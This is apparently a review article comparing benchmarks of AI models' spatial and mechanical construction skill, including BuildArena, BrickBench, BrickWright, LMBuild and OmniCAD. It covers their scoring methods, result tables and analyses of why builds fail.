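Each torch heats a ball of radius 0.3 around a point one unit below its mounting, so the heat reaches down to height 0.7. The top of each cannon is at 0.75, so the heated region overlaps it by 0.05 in height. The rocket weighs only 5.85, and with both cannons hot it can lift a mass of 27.5. It needs cannons on both sides because a single one would push off-centre and tip it over.

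Suppose Builder puts the first wooden block on the north face of the stone cube instead of on top. The second block still goes on the first, and the torches on the second. The software accepts each step because no parts overlap and every face is free. But the torches are now one unit too far north and one unit too low, so their heat misses the cannons by at least 0.2 units. The cold cannons can lift only 3.2, which is too little to move the rocket. Guidance could catch the mistake only by working out from the listed positions where the heat ends up.

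### Results by category and level

Each model attempted each task 64 times, and the table shows how many attempts succeeded. The first eight models are from 2025 or earlier. Qwen3.5-27B is a small open model that Xia and colleagues added for the conference version.

| Model | Transport 1 / 2 / 3 | Support 1 / 2 / 3 | Lift 1 / 2 / 3 | Total of 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 16 / 0 / 6 | 30 / 10 / 0 | 20 / 20 / 2 | 104 |
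| Seed-1.6 | 4 / 3 / 5 | 29 / 6 / 2 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 6 / 1 / 5 | 26 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 0 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 / 3 / 10 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 38 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 / 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 / 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4 / 0 / 1 | 16 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 28 |
| Qwen3 | 7 / 1 / 3 | 8 / 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 / 1 / 1 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 / 2 / 8 | 23 / 7 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 55 |

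On their project page, Xia and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 second and Seed-1.6 third, although Seed-1.6 succeeded more often.

The levels don't always get harder. In Transport, the first eight models succeeded 9 times at level 2 and 32 times at level 3. The larger load may have helped by leading the models to build bigger machines, since a wide platform is harder to tip over. Grok-4's machines, for example, grew from an average of 16 parts to 35.

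Building bridges got harder at each level, as intended, with 148 successes at level 1, 23 at level 2 and 2 at level 3. Levels 2 and 3 allow the model to build a bridge in separate sections, and Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining them. But the gap the bridge must span also doubles at each level, and a longer bridge needs to be stronger even if the model builds it in one piece.

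The two rocket tasks make a better comparison because they share a goal, and the main change is that level 3 requires two sections. Grok-4 fell from 20 successes to 2. Its level 3 results averaged 1.1 parts, so most attempts produced little or nothing to launch. Seed-1.6 averaged 0.0 parts. Level 3 therefore mostly tested whether a model could complete the building process at all.

### Load, height, distance and cost

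Counting failures, Grok-4's bridges carried an average of 211 units of weight at level 1 and 45 at level 2. Rockets are measured by the greatest height they reach. At level 2, Grok-4 averaged 891 units and the next best model, Kimi K2, averaged 45. Most of the others averaged under 5, so their rockets hardly left the ground.

Distance is a less useful measure than the number of successes. Qwen3 had the highest average distance in level 3 transport, 21.5 units, but succeeded only three times. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 7.3 units and succeeded ten times. The target is 14 units away, so some of Qwen3's machines must have gone well past it.

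Grok-4 used about 46 requests and 300,000 input tokens on a level 1 bridge. On the level 3 bridge, Seed-1.6 used 293 requests and 5.4 million input tokens per attempt. It succeeded in two of 64 attempts, so it used about 170 million tokens per working bridge. GPT-5, which was added in the conference version, used 7.3 million per attempt on the same task. Xia and colleagues found that many failed attempts used far more tokens than the best constructions did.

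### Where builds go wrong

Most steps the software rejected were attachment errors, in which the model tried to put a part where it would overlap another or on a face that was already taken. When building bridges, models also often tried to brace two faces that were already joined. Xia and colleagues conclude that models lose track of the structure as it changes.

These errors don't explain most of the failed bridges, though. The software refused only 1.4% of Seed-1.6's steps on level 1 bridges, yet 35 of the 64 bridges failed. A refused step does no lasting damage if the model corrects it. The breakdown of errors covers only refused steps, so it doesn't show how many finished machines failed because of a misaligned part or how many failed because the design was wrong.

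The software can miss alignment errors, as with the misplaced torches. Similarly, it can miss a misplaced powered wheel, which turns in the plane of the face it is attached to, so it rolls on the side of a chassis but lies flat and useless underneath. Other machines may have every part in its intended place but still fail because of their design, such as a bridge that is too weak for its load.

*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports all of these problems in BesiegeField, a test that uses the same game but has the model write a whole machine as a program, without having each step checked. Common faults were parts facing the wrong way, parts attached to the wrong neighbour, missing supports and poor choices of mechanism. Some models described a sensible machine and then wrote a program for something else, similar to the MineAnyBuild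 case in which a street lamp came out as a cube of copper. Other models often built better machines when given a design that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoned out, but they still had trouble turning it into correct attachments.

### Designs that resemble human engineering

Some of the successful structures resemble an engineer's designs. Grok-4 braced a level 2 bridge with trusses, and some vehicles steered by driving their left and right wheels differently. DeepSeek-V3.1 built wheels into a bridge to steady it, because the wheels brake automatically when they stop. For Transport, models sometimes proposed carriers driven by propulsion instead of wheels.

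Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn something about space from written descriptions of structures. The trusses are better evidence for this than the steering, because the level 1 vehicle prompt includes a note that wheels can't swivel and an instruction to find another way to steer. Xia and colleagues don't report how often such designs appeared or whether the braced bridges carried more weight.

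GPT-4o and GPT-5 did worse on level 1 bridges when the prompt described a well-engineered example, a bridge that could carry 1,000 units. Xia and colleagues conclude that the task requires spatial reasoning rather than imitation. But the example may have been too big. It has 51 blocks and 28 braces, about twice as many parts as GPT-4o normally used, and every extra part is another chance to make a mistake.

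### Second attempts and other ways of working

The score also depends on how the work is divided among roles. With all five roles, Seed-1.6 had a 45% success rate on level 1 bridges. With Builder alone, the rate was 23%, and the software rejected 45% of the steps. With Guidance and Builder, it was only 5%, so adding a role doesn't always help. The full team's advantage was less consistent on level 2 tasks.

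Xia and colleagues also gave Seed-1.6 the simulation results for 18 of its failed level 1 bridges and let it try again. It fixed 13 on the first retry and all 18 by the fourth. The feedback probably helped, because at a success rate of 45%, a single fresh attempt at each bridge would have fixed only about eight. Some of the improvement is due to the extra attempts, since four fresh attempts without feedback would produce a working bridge about 91% of the time.

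Feedback helped much less with rockets. Three models that had never built a working level 2 rocket got four more rounds, with an extra agent to analyse each failure. None succeeded more than twice in 64 attempts in any round. Adding wood can often fix a weak bridge, and Seed-1.6's bridges did get bigger, but it can't fix a rocket whose torch is too far from its cannon.

Zhang and colleagues also watched people with little experience of the game build machines in BesiegeField. These people found it hard too, but they switched between quick trials and complete redesigns, while the models tended to keep adjusting their first idea. Claude Opus 4.6 also kept adjusting its first idea for the T in BuilderBench.

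### Evidence from newer models

The ICML page for *BuildArena* reports that twelve models were tested. They are the original eight, GPT-5 and three small open models, so none of the leading models of 2026 is included. Xia and colleagues' conference slides mention a "BuildArena 2.0" challenge, but nobody appears to have published results from it.

The closest evidence on current models comes from *Can It Actually Work?* (October 2026) by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who also created BesiegeField. They asked agents to design 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches and alarm clocks. The agents shaped the parts themselves and had three hours to test and revise each design in a simulator. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 22 tasks and Grok 4.6 on 19. Claude Fable 5.1 did best of the four models tested but solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks. Together the four models solved 34 of the 46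 tasks. They were weakest where parts must grip, slide, lock or release.

These scores are much higher than those in BuildArena, but the agents had far more help. When they had only the requirements and had to devise their own tests, GPT-6 Astra solved one task and Grok 4.6 solved three. With a simulator, they solved eight and ten. They reached the full scores only when they also got tests of every required function and measurements showing what had gone wrong. In one case, Grok 4.6's door latch opened properly but didn't catch again when the door closed. The agent found the fault from the tests and fixed it by adding a shoulder to the latch.

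Removing the pictures made little difference. GPT-6 Astra still solved 20 tasks and Grok 4.6 solved 18, because the agents got most of their information about shapes and positions from the design programs and the simulator.

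## BrickBench: designing LEGO models that can be built

BuildArena gives AI models six kinds of part to build with. LEGO has thousands, and a part that sits half a millimetre out of place can make a model impossible to build. *BrickBench*, released in October 2026, tests whether an agent can design a LEGO model that matches a written request and that a person could build from real parts. Five of the eleven agents produced a physically valid model for all 300 requests when they had software for placing and checking parts. Without that software, GPT-6 Astra, the highest-rated agent, produced valid models for 40% of the requests.

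### Three settings

Each setting has 100 requests, which a language model wrote and people checked. Some are a few words long, such as one for a pelican on a bicycle, but most are more detailed. One describes a dog in a small hat sitting calmly at a table in a burning room, with a coffee mug in front of it.

| Setting | Parts the agent may use | Average length of request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | up to 400, from 14,441 types | 45 words |
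| Set | 400 to 4,000, from the same types | 57 words |
| Alt-Build | only the 783 pieces of one retail set, which has 104 types | 31 words |

The agent submits its model in LDraw, a text format that hobbyists use for digital LEGO. Each line specifies a part and its colour, position and orientation. LDraw has no physical checks, so a file can put two bricks in the same place or leave one hanging in the air.

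### Placing and checking parts

The agents work in the BrickAgent environment. Its tools let them search the part library, measure and mirror parts, combine sections, and render the model from any side. An agent can place a part by giving coordinates or by naming the two connectors to join. It can also run a checker that identifies the parts at fault, whereas the AI models in MineAnyBuild had to write their plans without feedback. Agents get up to 300 turns per request.

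To decide which parts are connected, the checker uses labels from an earlier project, *BrickNet* (Kulits and Schmid, 2026), which marked the connectors on each part in the library and sorted them into five types. A stud can turn in its hole, a hinge can also be flipped, an axle can slide as well, a ball rotates freely, and a fixed connector doesn't move. Two parts count as connected if compatible connectors line up.

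Collisions are harder to define. Real LEGO parts hold together by squeezing each other slightly, so accurate digital copies of two joined parts always overlap a little. Kulits and Schmid therefore moved every face of every part inwards by 0.1 mm before testing for overlap, so a brick can sit up to 0.2 mm too far into its neighbour without causing a collision. That distance is small compared with the 8 mm spacing between studs.

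To test stability, the checker treats each group of connected parts as one solid object and simulates gravity. The model passes if no point moves more than about 1.2 mm, three-quarters of the height of a stud. A model with a bird hovering over a tree would fail because the bird would fall.

The simulation ignores how strongly the parts grip. If a single stud joins a long, heavy arm to a heavier tower, the simulation treats the two as one solid object and passes the model as long as the whole balances, though the real arm might fall off. *A Compiler for LEGO Models* (Maier, 2026) describes bricky, a newer checking tool that accounts for grip. It assumes that one stud holds 2.94 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. According to its documentation, a model that passes can still come apart, since grip varies with wear, colour and temperature.

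BrickBench's definition of a valid model doesn't cover the building order either, so a valid model could contain a brick that nobody can insert because its neighbours block the way. *DailyBrick* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that produces brick-by-brick instructions along with the model and takes into account whether each step can be carried out.

### Results with the tools

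To measure how well a LEGO model fits the request, software splits the request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a dog and whether it is brown. An AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, answers them from eight pictures of the LEGO model. If the judge finds no dog, every question about the dog counts as failed.

| Agent | Valid, all settings (%) | Valid, Set only (%) | Requirements met (%) | Cost per model ($) |
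|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 95 | 4.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 6.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 16.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 86 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 97 | 86 | 3.70 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 79 | 85 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94 | 87 | 81 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 100 | 79 | 0.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 80 | 68 | 72 | 6.68 |
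| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92 | 89 | 59 | 0.54 |

The agents can run the same physical checks before they submit, so a score of 100% mainly shows that an agent kept correcting its model until it passed. The nine agents in the original line-up (all but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) failed on 137 of 2,700 requests. They delivered nothing in 44 of those cases, an unstable model in 41, a model with collisions in 31 and a model that broke the rules on parts in 21.

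The checks also allow a design to consist of several unconnected groups of bricks, since a scene can include separate objects, and the simulated friction is high enough to stop the groups from sliding. A valid design may therefore be difficult to pick up in one piece. In the Set setting, designs by the Qwen, DeepSeek, Muse and GLM models averaged between 23 and 40 groups, compared with two to four for GPT-6 Astra, the two Sol models and the two Opus models.

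Every agent met at least 91% of the colour requirements, while texture scores ranged from 49% to 83%. These figures depend on Gemma reading the pictures correctly, and the human ratings in *BrickBench* don't test Gemma's yes-or-no answers.

Two language models trained to build with LEGO did much worse, although the team tested them only in the Model setting, where fit is easiest. BrickNet's largest model avoided collisions in 26% of cases and met 18% of the requirements. BrickGPT, which uses eight types of rectangular brick, always produced a valid structure but met only 2% of the requirements. Both are much cheaper, though, and BrickNet's model costs about 0.06 cents per build.

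### Without the tools

The team then repeated the test with two agents that had only a coding environment, the part library and an introduction to the LDraw format.

| Agent | Valid (%) | Colliding pairs of parts | Separate groups | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 100 | 0 | 2 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without | 40 | 7 | 6 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with tools | 100 | 0 | 5 | 79 |
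| GPT-5.6 Luna, without | under 1 | 156 | 83 | 81 |

GPT-5.6 Luna produced one valid model in 300 attempts. Yet its models fitted the requests slightly better than before, and an AI judge comparing pictures rated them higher, by a margin equivalent to winning about 59% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra's rating hardly changed. Having to keep a model buildable apparently restricts the weaker agent's designs somewhat.

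So both agents could work out what the object should look like and roughly where its parts belonged, but they couldn't reliably get hundreds of positions right to a fraction of a millimetre. Pictures don't reveal this kind of error, because a brick half a millimetre too far left looks fine.

GPT-6 Astra's errors also seem to cluster. Its models average seven colliding pairs of bricks, but the valid 40% have none, so the other 60% must average about 12 each. Independent random errors would have affected more models, with fewer collisions in each. One plausible cause is a wrong distance in a line of code that places a whole row of bricks.

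Exact positions are especially hard to calculate for tilted parts. If a hinge tilts an arm upwards by 30 degrees, a brick 80 mm along the arm is 69.3 mm from the hinge horizontally and 40 mm above it. If the agent gets the angle wrong by one degree, the brick is off by 1.4 mm, seven times the 0.2 mm margin, and anything attached to it is misplaced too.

Kulits and Schmid avoided such calculations by training language models to name the connectors that join each new part to the structure, and leaving the coordinates to software. For comparison, they trained the same models to write positions directly. In sequences of 100 parts, the largest model placed an average of 97 parts by naming connectors before the first unreadable or unattached one, compared with 50 by writing positions. But collisions appeared after about 20 parts with either method. A connector determines how a part lines up with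 its neighbour, but the part may still hit something else.

Another way to prevent collisions is to check for them before the language model places a part. In *BriConstrain*, Magar, Hertz and colleagues (2026) let the model choose the next part and the part it attaches to. Their software then looks up the known ways of joining the two, tries each in the structure so far and blocks those that would collide. This raised the share of collision-free builds from 31% to 91% for BrickNet's largest model, and from 15% to 65% for a model of their own that writes positions as numbers. The software's list lacks some ways of attaching parts, particularly axles, which can turn and slide by any amount.

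### Which of the tools matter

BrickBench removed all of BrickAgent's tools at once, so it can't show which ones the agents needed. *BrickWright* (Pun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of help separately. One is a set of building commands that snap parts to a grid or join them by their connectors. The other is a checker for collisions and floating parts. Its 512 requests describe existing LEGO models with up to 100 parts. The table shows the percentage of valid models.

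| Agent | Neither | Commands only | Checker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 53 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33 | 59 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69 | not tested | not tested | 100 |

The checker improved validity more than the building commands did, but GPT-6 Luna's 99.6% with the checker alone is misleading because it came from building very simple LEGO models. Without the building commands, its average model shrank from 27 parts to seven, and its fit to the request dropped by half. With the checker alone, GPT-6.1 Sol kept its models almost as large and as close to the request, but at twice the cost.

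Without tools, GPT-6 Astra did better in BrickWright than in BrickBench (69% against 40%), probably because BrickWright's LEGO models are much smaller and aren't tested for tipping over. Even with the building commands, it passed the first check in only 55% of cases, but it had passed by the second in 88%. About nine in ten failures of the physical checks were due to collisions. Claude Haiku 5.5 had more trouble joining everything into one piece.

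Agents working "without tools" could still write their own. Pun and colleagues looked at the programs GPT-6 Astra wrote when it had neither kind of help, and found that it had written its own checker in 83% of cases. Those checkers evidently missed many errors, since 31% of its LEGO models were still invalid. A program that treats every part as a simple box, for example, would get slopes, arches and clips wrong. The 40% in BrickBench is therefore better read as the precision of an agent with homemade tools. An AI model that had to write all the positions in one go would presumably do worse.

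### Bricks in a single answer

*Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested models in roughly that way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received a list of the filled cells in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. It had to fill the same cells with eight types of brick, listing each brick's size and position, without code or a checker.

Only 2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's structures were free of collisions. On average, only 28% of the cells filled in either its structure or the target were filled in both. For shapes small enough to fit within the length limit, the model could have matched the target exactly and avoided collisions by putting a 1 × 1 brick in every cell on the list, though the columns wouldn't have held together. Gemini's average stability score was 0.91 out of 1, but that average excludes invalid structures.

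Xu and colleagues conclude that building with bricks is fundamentally hard for language models of any size, but their prompt may have contributed to the failure. The version printed in the paper omits the rule that bricks mustn't overlap and any explanation of which way a brick points. A "1x4" brick at (5, 6, 0) is meant to extend along the y axis, from 6 to 9, but a model could reasonably extend it along the x axis, from 5 to 8. Two other large models produced no readable bricks, which suggests that the format was part of the problem.

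The same paper provides evidence against its conclusion. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, first on examples and then by rewarding it for structures that matched the shape, held together and had no collisions. It then avoided collisions in 99% of cases without a checker. Although only 49% of its structures were fully connected, the result shows that a language model can learn much of the precision Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked, at least on a small grid with simple bricks.

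Unlike these tests, *Brick-Composer* (2026) requires an agent to read a part's position from a picture. Multimodal models follow a LEGO manual, and at each step they must identify the right brick and then give its position and orientation. According to the project page, special training raised the share of entirely correct steps from under 1% to around 15%.

### Rating the designs

Two LEGO models can both be valid and fit the request while one is much better designed. *BrickBench* compares design quality by showing an AI judge four views of each of two agents' models for the same request. The judge doesn't see the request. It picks the model that is better designed by the standards of an official LEGO set, based on how well the pieces are used and ignoring the subject. It sees each pair twice, once in each order, because judges can favour whichever model comes first.

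The team turns the results into ratings of the kind chess players have. If two agents have ratings A and B, the expected share of comparisons that the first one wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Each 400-point increase in a model's lead multiplies its odds of winning by ten. GPT-6 Astra leads GLM 5.3 Flash by 545 points, so its odds of winning are 10^(545/400), or about 23 to 1, which is a chance of about 96%.

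| Agent | Design rating | How often the judge would prefer GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1299 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1287 | 52% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1286 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1108 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 988 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 879 | 92% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 753 | 96% |

The top three are too close to separate. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna produced only valid LEGO models but rank far below the leaders, so the design rating captures differences that the physical checks miss. The size of the LEGO models may explain part of the gap, since more parts allow more detail. In the Model setting, GPT-6 Astra used 217 parts on average, while GLM used 27.

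To check the judge, the team had 102 people compare 40 pairs each, which gave 4,080 judgments. The human ratings put the same agent ahead as the AI judge in 34 of the 36 possible pairings of the nine agents. This is good evidence for the order of the agents, but it doesn't show that the judge agrees with people on individual models. The judge was also more decisive than the raters, so people would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra to GLM less than 96% of the time.

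### Telling agents' models from people's

In a separate study, five people familiar with LEGO design compared pairs of models, one from the test and one designed by a person, and tried to pick the human design. They were right in 323 of 360 comparisons (90%). They mistook GPT-6 Astra's model for the human one in 4 of 21 pairs, a higher rate than for any other agent. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 42%.

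*BrickBench* interprets the result as a gap in design quality, citing the agents' weaker proportions, surface detail and use of parts. But the raters were asked who made each model, not which one was better. The two models in a pair had a similar number of parts but showed different subjects, because nobody has designed models by hand for these requests. A rater who saw a pelican on a bicycle next to an ordinary car might have guessed correctly from the subject alone. The 360 comparisons also include models by BrickNet and BrickGPT, and BrickGPT's are easy to spot because they have only one colour.

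Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were released after both human studies. The AI judge rates their designs about the same as GPT-6 Astra's, so they might be as easy to tell from human work as Astra's are, but no one has tested this. In a fairer comparison, experienced designers would build for the same requests, and raters would say which design they prefer.

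## LMBuild and OmniCAD: fitting parts together and making the result work

BrickBench checks whether a person could build a LEGO model, but a LEGO wheelchair would pass even if its wheels couldn't turn. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the result works. It has agents construct 200 real objects, then scores each one for structure, meaning how well it holds together, and operability, meaning whether someone could use it for its purpose. In October 2026, the four leading models scored about 89 out of 100 for structure but between 19 and 22 for operability.

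### Building a wheelchair

The objects include furniture, LEGO models, mechanical assemblies and 34 open-source products, such as a 3D printer, a ventilator and a computer mouse. In the standard setting, the agent receives only the object's name and a picture. It can take parts from a pool that holds at least three times as many as it needs, or make new ones by combining and cutting simple solids such as boxes and cylinders. It has up to 160 tool calls, including six automatic checks.

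In one example, GPT-6 Astra builds a wheelchair. It selects some parts, makes others, and places and adjusts them. It then declares the joints, materials and order of assembly.

Suppose a rear wheel is 60 cm across. The agent must stand it upright beside the frame, with its centre 30 cm above the floor. A joint defines how the wheel and frame can move relative to each other. LMBuild has several types, including revolute joints, which turn within limits; continuous joints, which turn without limit; and prismatic joints, which slide. The wheel needs a continuous joint whose axis runs from left to right through the hub. If the agent makes the axis vertical, the wheel will swing round like a revolving door. A front castor needs two joints, one that lets its fork swivel and one that lets its wheel roll.

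For the assembly sequence, the agent lists every part once. Software then checks, for each part in turn, that the part can slide into place without passing through earlier ones and that the group it joins rests on the ground without tipping over. Every part goes straight to its final position, so if the wheelchair's frame comes first, it hovers in the air and the step fails. Half of the sequence score depends on how many steps succeed before the first failure, so this order loses at least half of the marks. A person could put the frame on a stand or turn it upside down, but the test allows neither.

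### Four levels of scoring

Each level is the average of three scores from 0 to 100:

- Structural soundness covers whether the parts form one connected object, whether they run through each other, and how easily the object tips over.
- Function covers the overall shape, the presence of the necessary parts, and the joints.
- Design covers how sensibly the agent divided the object into parts, how good it looks, and how closely it matches the picture.
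- Physical realization covers the assembly sequence, the materials and operability.

The stability score uses the angle at which an object would start to tip over. If its centre of mass is at height h and a horizontal distance d from the nearest edge of its base, the angle is arctan(d/h). With the centre of mass 50 cm high and 25 cm from the edge, a wheelchair would tip at about 27 degrees. The score depends on how this angle compares with the real object's, and on how hard a sideways push the object could withstand at its top.

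The collision rule is lenient. Two parts count as colliding only if they overlap by more than one cubic centimetre and by more than 10% of the smaller part's volume (25% if a valid joint connects them). Two 10 cm cubes could overlap by 9 mm and pass, while BrickBench allows bricks to overlap by only 0.2 mm. A screw smaller than one cubic centimetre would never count as colliding, because the overlap can't exceed the screw's own volume.

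The scoring is much stricter for joints. The software gives each joint six marks between 0 and 1 and multiplies them together. The marks cover the joint's type, axis, position and range, which parts move with it, and whether those parts can move without hitting anything. A joint with 0.8 on all six would score only 0.26.

Operability depends on a list of capabilities, each with several requirements, and the lowest-scoring requirement sets the score for that capability. If a wheelchair's brake needs a lever and the agent left it out, the brake scores zero even if the rest of it is good. A physics simulator tests movement. To test rolling, it pushes the object for 1.5 seconds with a force equal to a tenth of the object's weight. The object gets full marks if it travels 27.6 cm without tilting by 15 degrees or more. That is about a quarter of the distance it would cover without friction, so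 the wheels don't have to turn very freely.

Two AI judges contribute to the design scores, which Liu and colleagues calibrated against ratings from four volunteers. The calibrated scores ranked six systems in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people less well on individual objects.

### Sound structures with missing parts

The table shows the four leading models and two of the strongest open ones. The last five rows break down some of the level scores.

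| Score out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural soundness | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 83 | 79 |
| Function | 50 | 42 | 47 | 47 | 28 | 26 |
| Design | 74 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 53 | 49 |
| Physical realization | 54 | 57 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 52 |
| Necessary parts | 45 | 39 | 45 | 44 | 29 | 27 |
| Joints | 42 | 38 | 43 | 43 | 17 | 21 |
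| Assembly sequence | 61 | 66 | 59 | 69 | 75 | 60 |
| Materials | 80 | 88 | 84 | 76 | 86 | 85 |
| Operability | 19 | 19 | 22 | 21 | 11 | 10 |

The leading models score near the maximum on collisions, at 96 or 97, but between 82 and 88 on connection and stability. GPT-6 Astra left at least one part disconnected in 21% of its designs, compared with 6.5% for each of the two Claude models in the table. Most of these faults were small gaps that an agent could easily close.

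The agents may have lost some of these points because of conflicting rules. In the prompt, parts count as connected if their surfaces touch. According to the paper's description of the scoring, they must also interlock, have a declared joint, or have a LEGO stud connection.

Missing parts are a more serious problem. In 55% to 69% of the four leading models' designs, at least half of the necessary parts were absent or in the wrong place. Claude Opus 5 made a toaster with a recognisable bread slot but no lever, timer or mechanism to eject the toast. GPT-6 Astra made an off-road vehicle whose wheels turned but which had no moving steering links. On about a third of the tasks, none of the capabilities worked.

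Liu and colleagues examined why movements failed across six closed models, the four in the table plus Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In 57% of cases, the agent had never built the part that should move. In another 17%, the part was there, but no joint could move it. In the remaining 26%, the joint had a fault, such as the wrong axis or range.

The average for physical realization hides these failures because good materials can make up for poor operability. Qwen3.5-27B ties with GPT-5.6 Sol on this average, although its operability score is about half as high. Qwen3.5-27B also has the best assembly score in the table, probably because its designs have fewer parts and so fewer steps that can go wrong.

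The leading models attempted each object only once, so most of the differences between their scores are too small to show which is better. Liu and colleagues give no scores for human designers or the original objects, so it's unclear how close to 100 a good design would score.

### Taking parts from the pool or making them

Liu and colleagues also tried two restricted settings on 25 of the objects. In one, the agent could use only parts from the pool, and in the other it had to make every part itself.

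Weaker models needed the pool of parts to score well. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 61.7 across soundness and design when it could only take parts from the pool, and 34.1 when it had to make its own. Some weak models scored lower even when making parts was only an option. The leading models did as well or better without the pool, and when they had both options, they more often chose to make their own parts. Restricting them to the pool could hurt them more than making them work without it, since its parts might not suit the design.

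Much of this difference comes from how correctly the models use the tool. Closed models succeeded in 95.7% of their attempts to make a part, compared with 51.7% for open models. Typical errors were listing the corners of a shape in the wrong direction or referring to a step in the part's program that didn't exist. Open models sometimes tried to attach a part they had failed to create, and 7.2 of every 100 of their tool calls referred to parts they had never placed, compared with 0.3 for closed models.

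### Extra feedback and a fuller description

Giving agents three rounds instead of one improved their results by only about 2%. After each round, they received pictures of the object and a report on faults such as collisions, loose parts and instability. The report didn't list the necessary parts, so an agent could learn from it that its toaster had a loose panel but not that it lacked a lever. Agents could already run similar checks during the first round.

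A detailed functional description helped much more. On average across the models tested, it raised the score for necessary parts by 10.3 points and for operability by 12.0, and it also improved the joints. Even with a 12-point gain, the leading models would score only 31 to 34 for operability.

This gain probably doesn't come from better spatial skill. The description of a toilet lists parts such as the bowl, cistern and fill valve, and which part passes water or motion to which. It also specifies that the flush handle swings relative to the cistern, but it gives no sizes or positions.

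A leading model has probably learned that toilets have flush handles, but an agent asked for a toilet probably builds what it sees in the picture without working out what else the object needs. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that agents are better at following stated requirements than at inferring them from an object's name. Some omissions are also understandable, since a person modeling a car from a photograph might leave out the fuel tank.

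The scoring may exaggerate the effect. The description comes from the same Wikipedia-based facts that the software uses to mark the design, so it partly gives away the answers. The software also relies heavily on the agent's own labels. When it checks for a part needed for operability, it can count a plain box labelled "thermostat" as a thermostat.

Weak spatial or mechanical skill still accounts for some failures. In 36% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 44% for Claude Opus 5, at least one joint had a fault such as the wrong type, axis or range. Some of the missing parts might also have failed to move properly if the agent had built them. Having the agent write its own list of parts and movements before it starts building could separate the causes. If its score then rose as much as it does with the ready-made description, the agent must have had the knowledge without using it.

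### A peg and a hole

Another way to test spatial skill is to give the agent all the parts, so that it only has to put them together. Engineers assemble parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software by defining mates. *AutoMate* (2021) describes mates as constraints between pairs of parts that determine where the parts sit and how they can still move. It reports that users of modern CAD tools spend roughly a third of their time on assembly.

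A loose peg 10 mm across has six degrees of freedom relative to a plate 20 mm thick with a hole 10.2 mm across. A mate that lines up the peg's axis with the hole's axis removes four of them, two sideways shifts and two tilts. The peg can still slide along the hole and turn. If it has a wide head, a second mate can hold the head flat against the plate, so that the peg can turn but not slide.

Interpenetration means two solid parts occupy the same space. The peg has 0.1 mm of room on each side, so if the agent places it 0.3 mm off centre, the peg overlaps the plate by 0.2 mm. Even a centred peg will hit the sides of the hole if it tilts by more than about 0.6 degrees. LMBuild would not count such errors because the overlap is far below a cubic centimetre.

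A check for interpenetration can't replace the mates, since a peg floating above the plate would pass it. Models' predictions of how parts fit together can also be plausible but miss the mating relation recorded in the original design, as *CADEngBench* (2026) found.

### Putting given parts in place

OmniCAD, a test from August 2026, applies this idea to industrial assembly, in which the agent must put given parts into exact poses. *AssemblyWorld* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sets similar tasks with 80 objects, 20 of them industrial. The agent can look at the parts from any side, move or turn them, and ask for a part's position, orientation and overall dimensions, but it must work out the detailed shape from pictures.

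Given step-by-step diagrams, GPT-6 Astra placed every part correctly in 11 of the 20 industrial objects, Claude Opus 5 in eight and GPT-5.6 Sol in two. A part counts as correct if its surface is close enough on average to where it belongs. The scoring doesn't check whether parts overlap, so a peg could pass even if it would jam in a real hole.

Across all types of object, GPT-6 Astra placed 80.9% of parts correctly but completed only 59.4% of assemblies. It rejoined 90% of objects broken into two pieces, but completed only 40% of the furniture, even with a picture of the finished item. The tasks differ in the number of parts and in how easy it is to tell where each part goes. Broken edges show where two fragments meet, while a shelf might fit at several heights.

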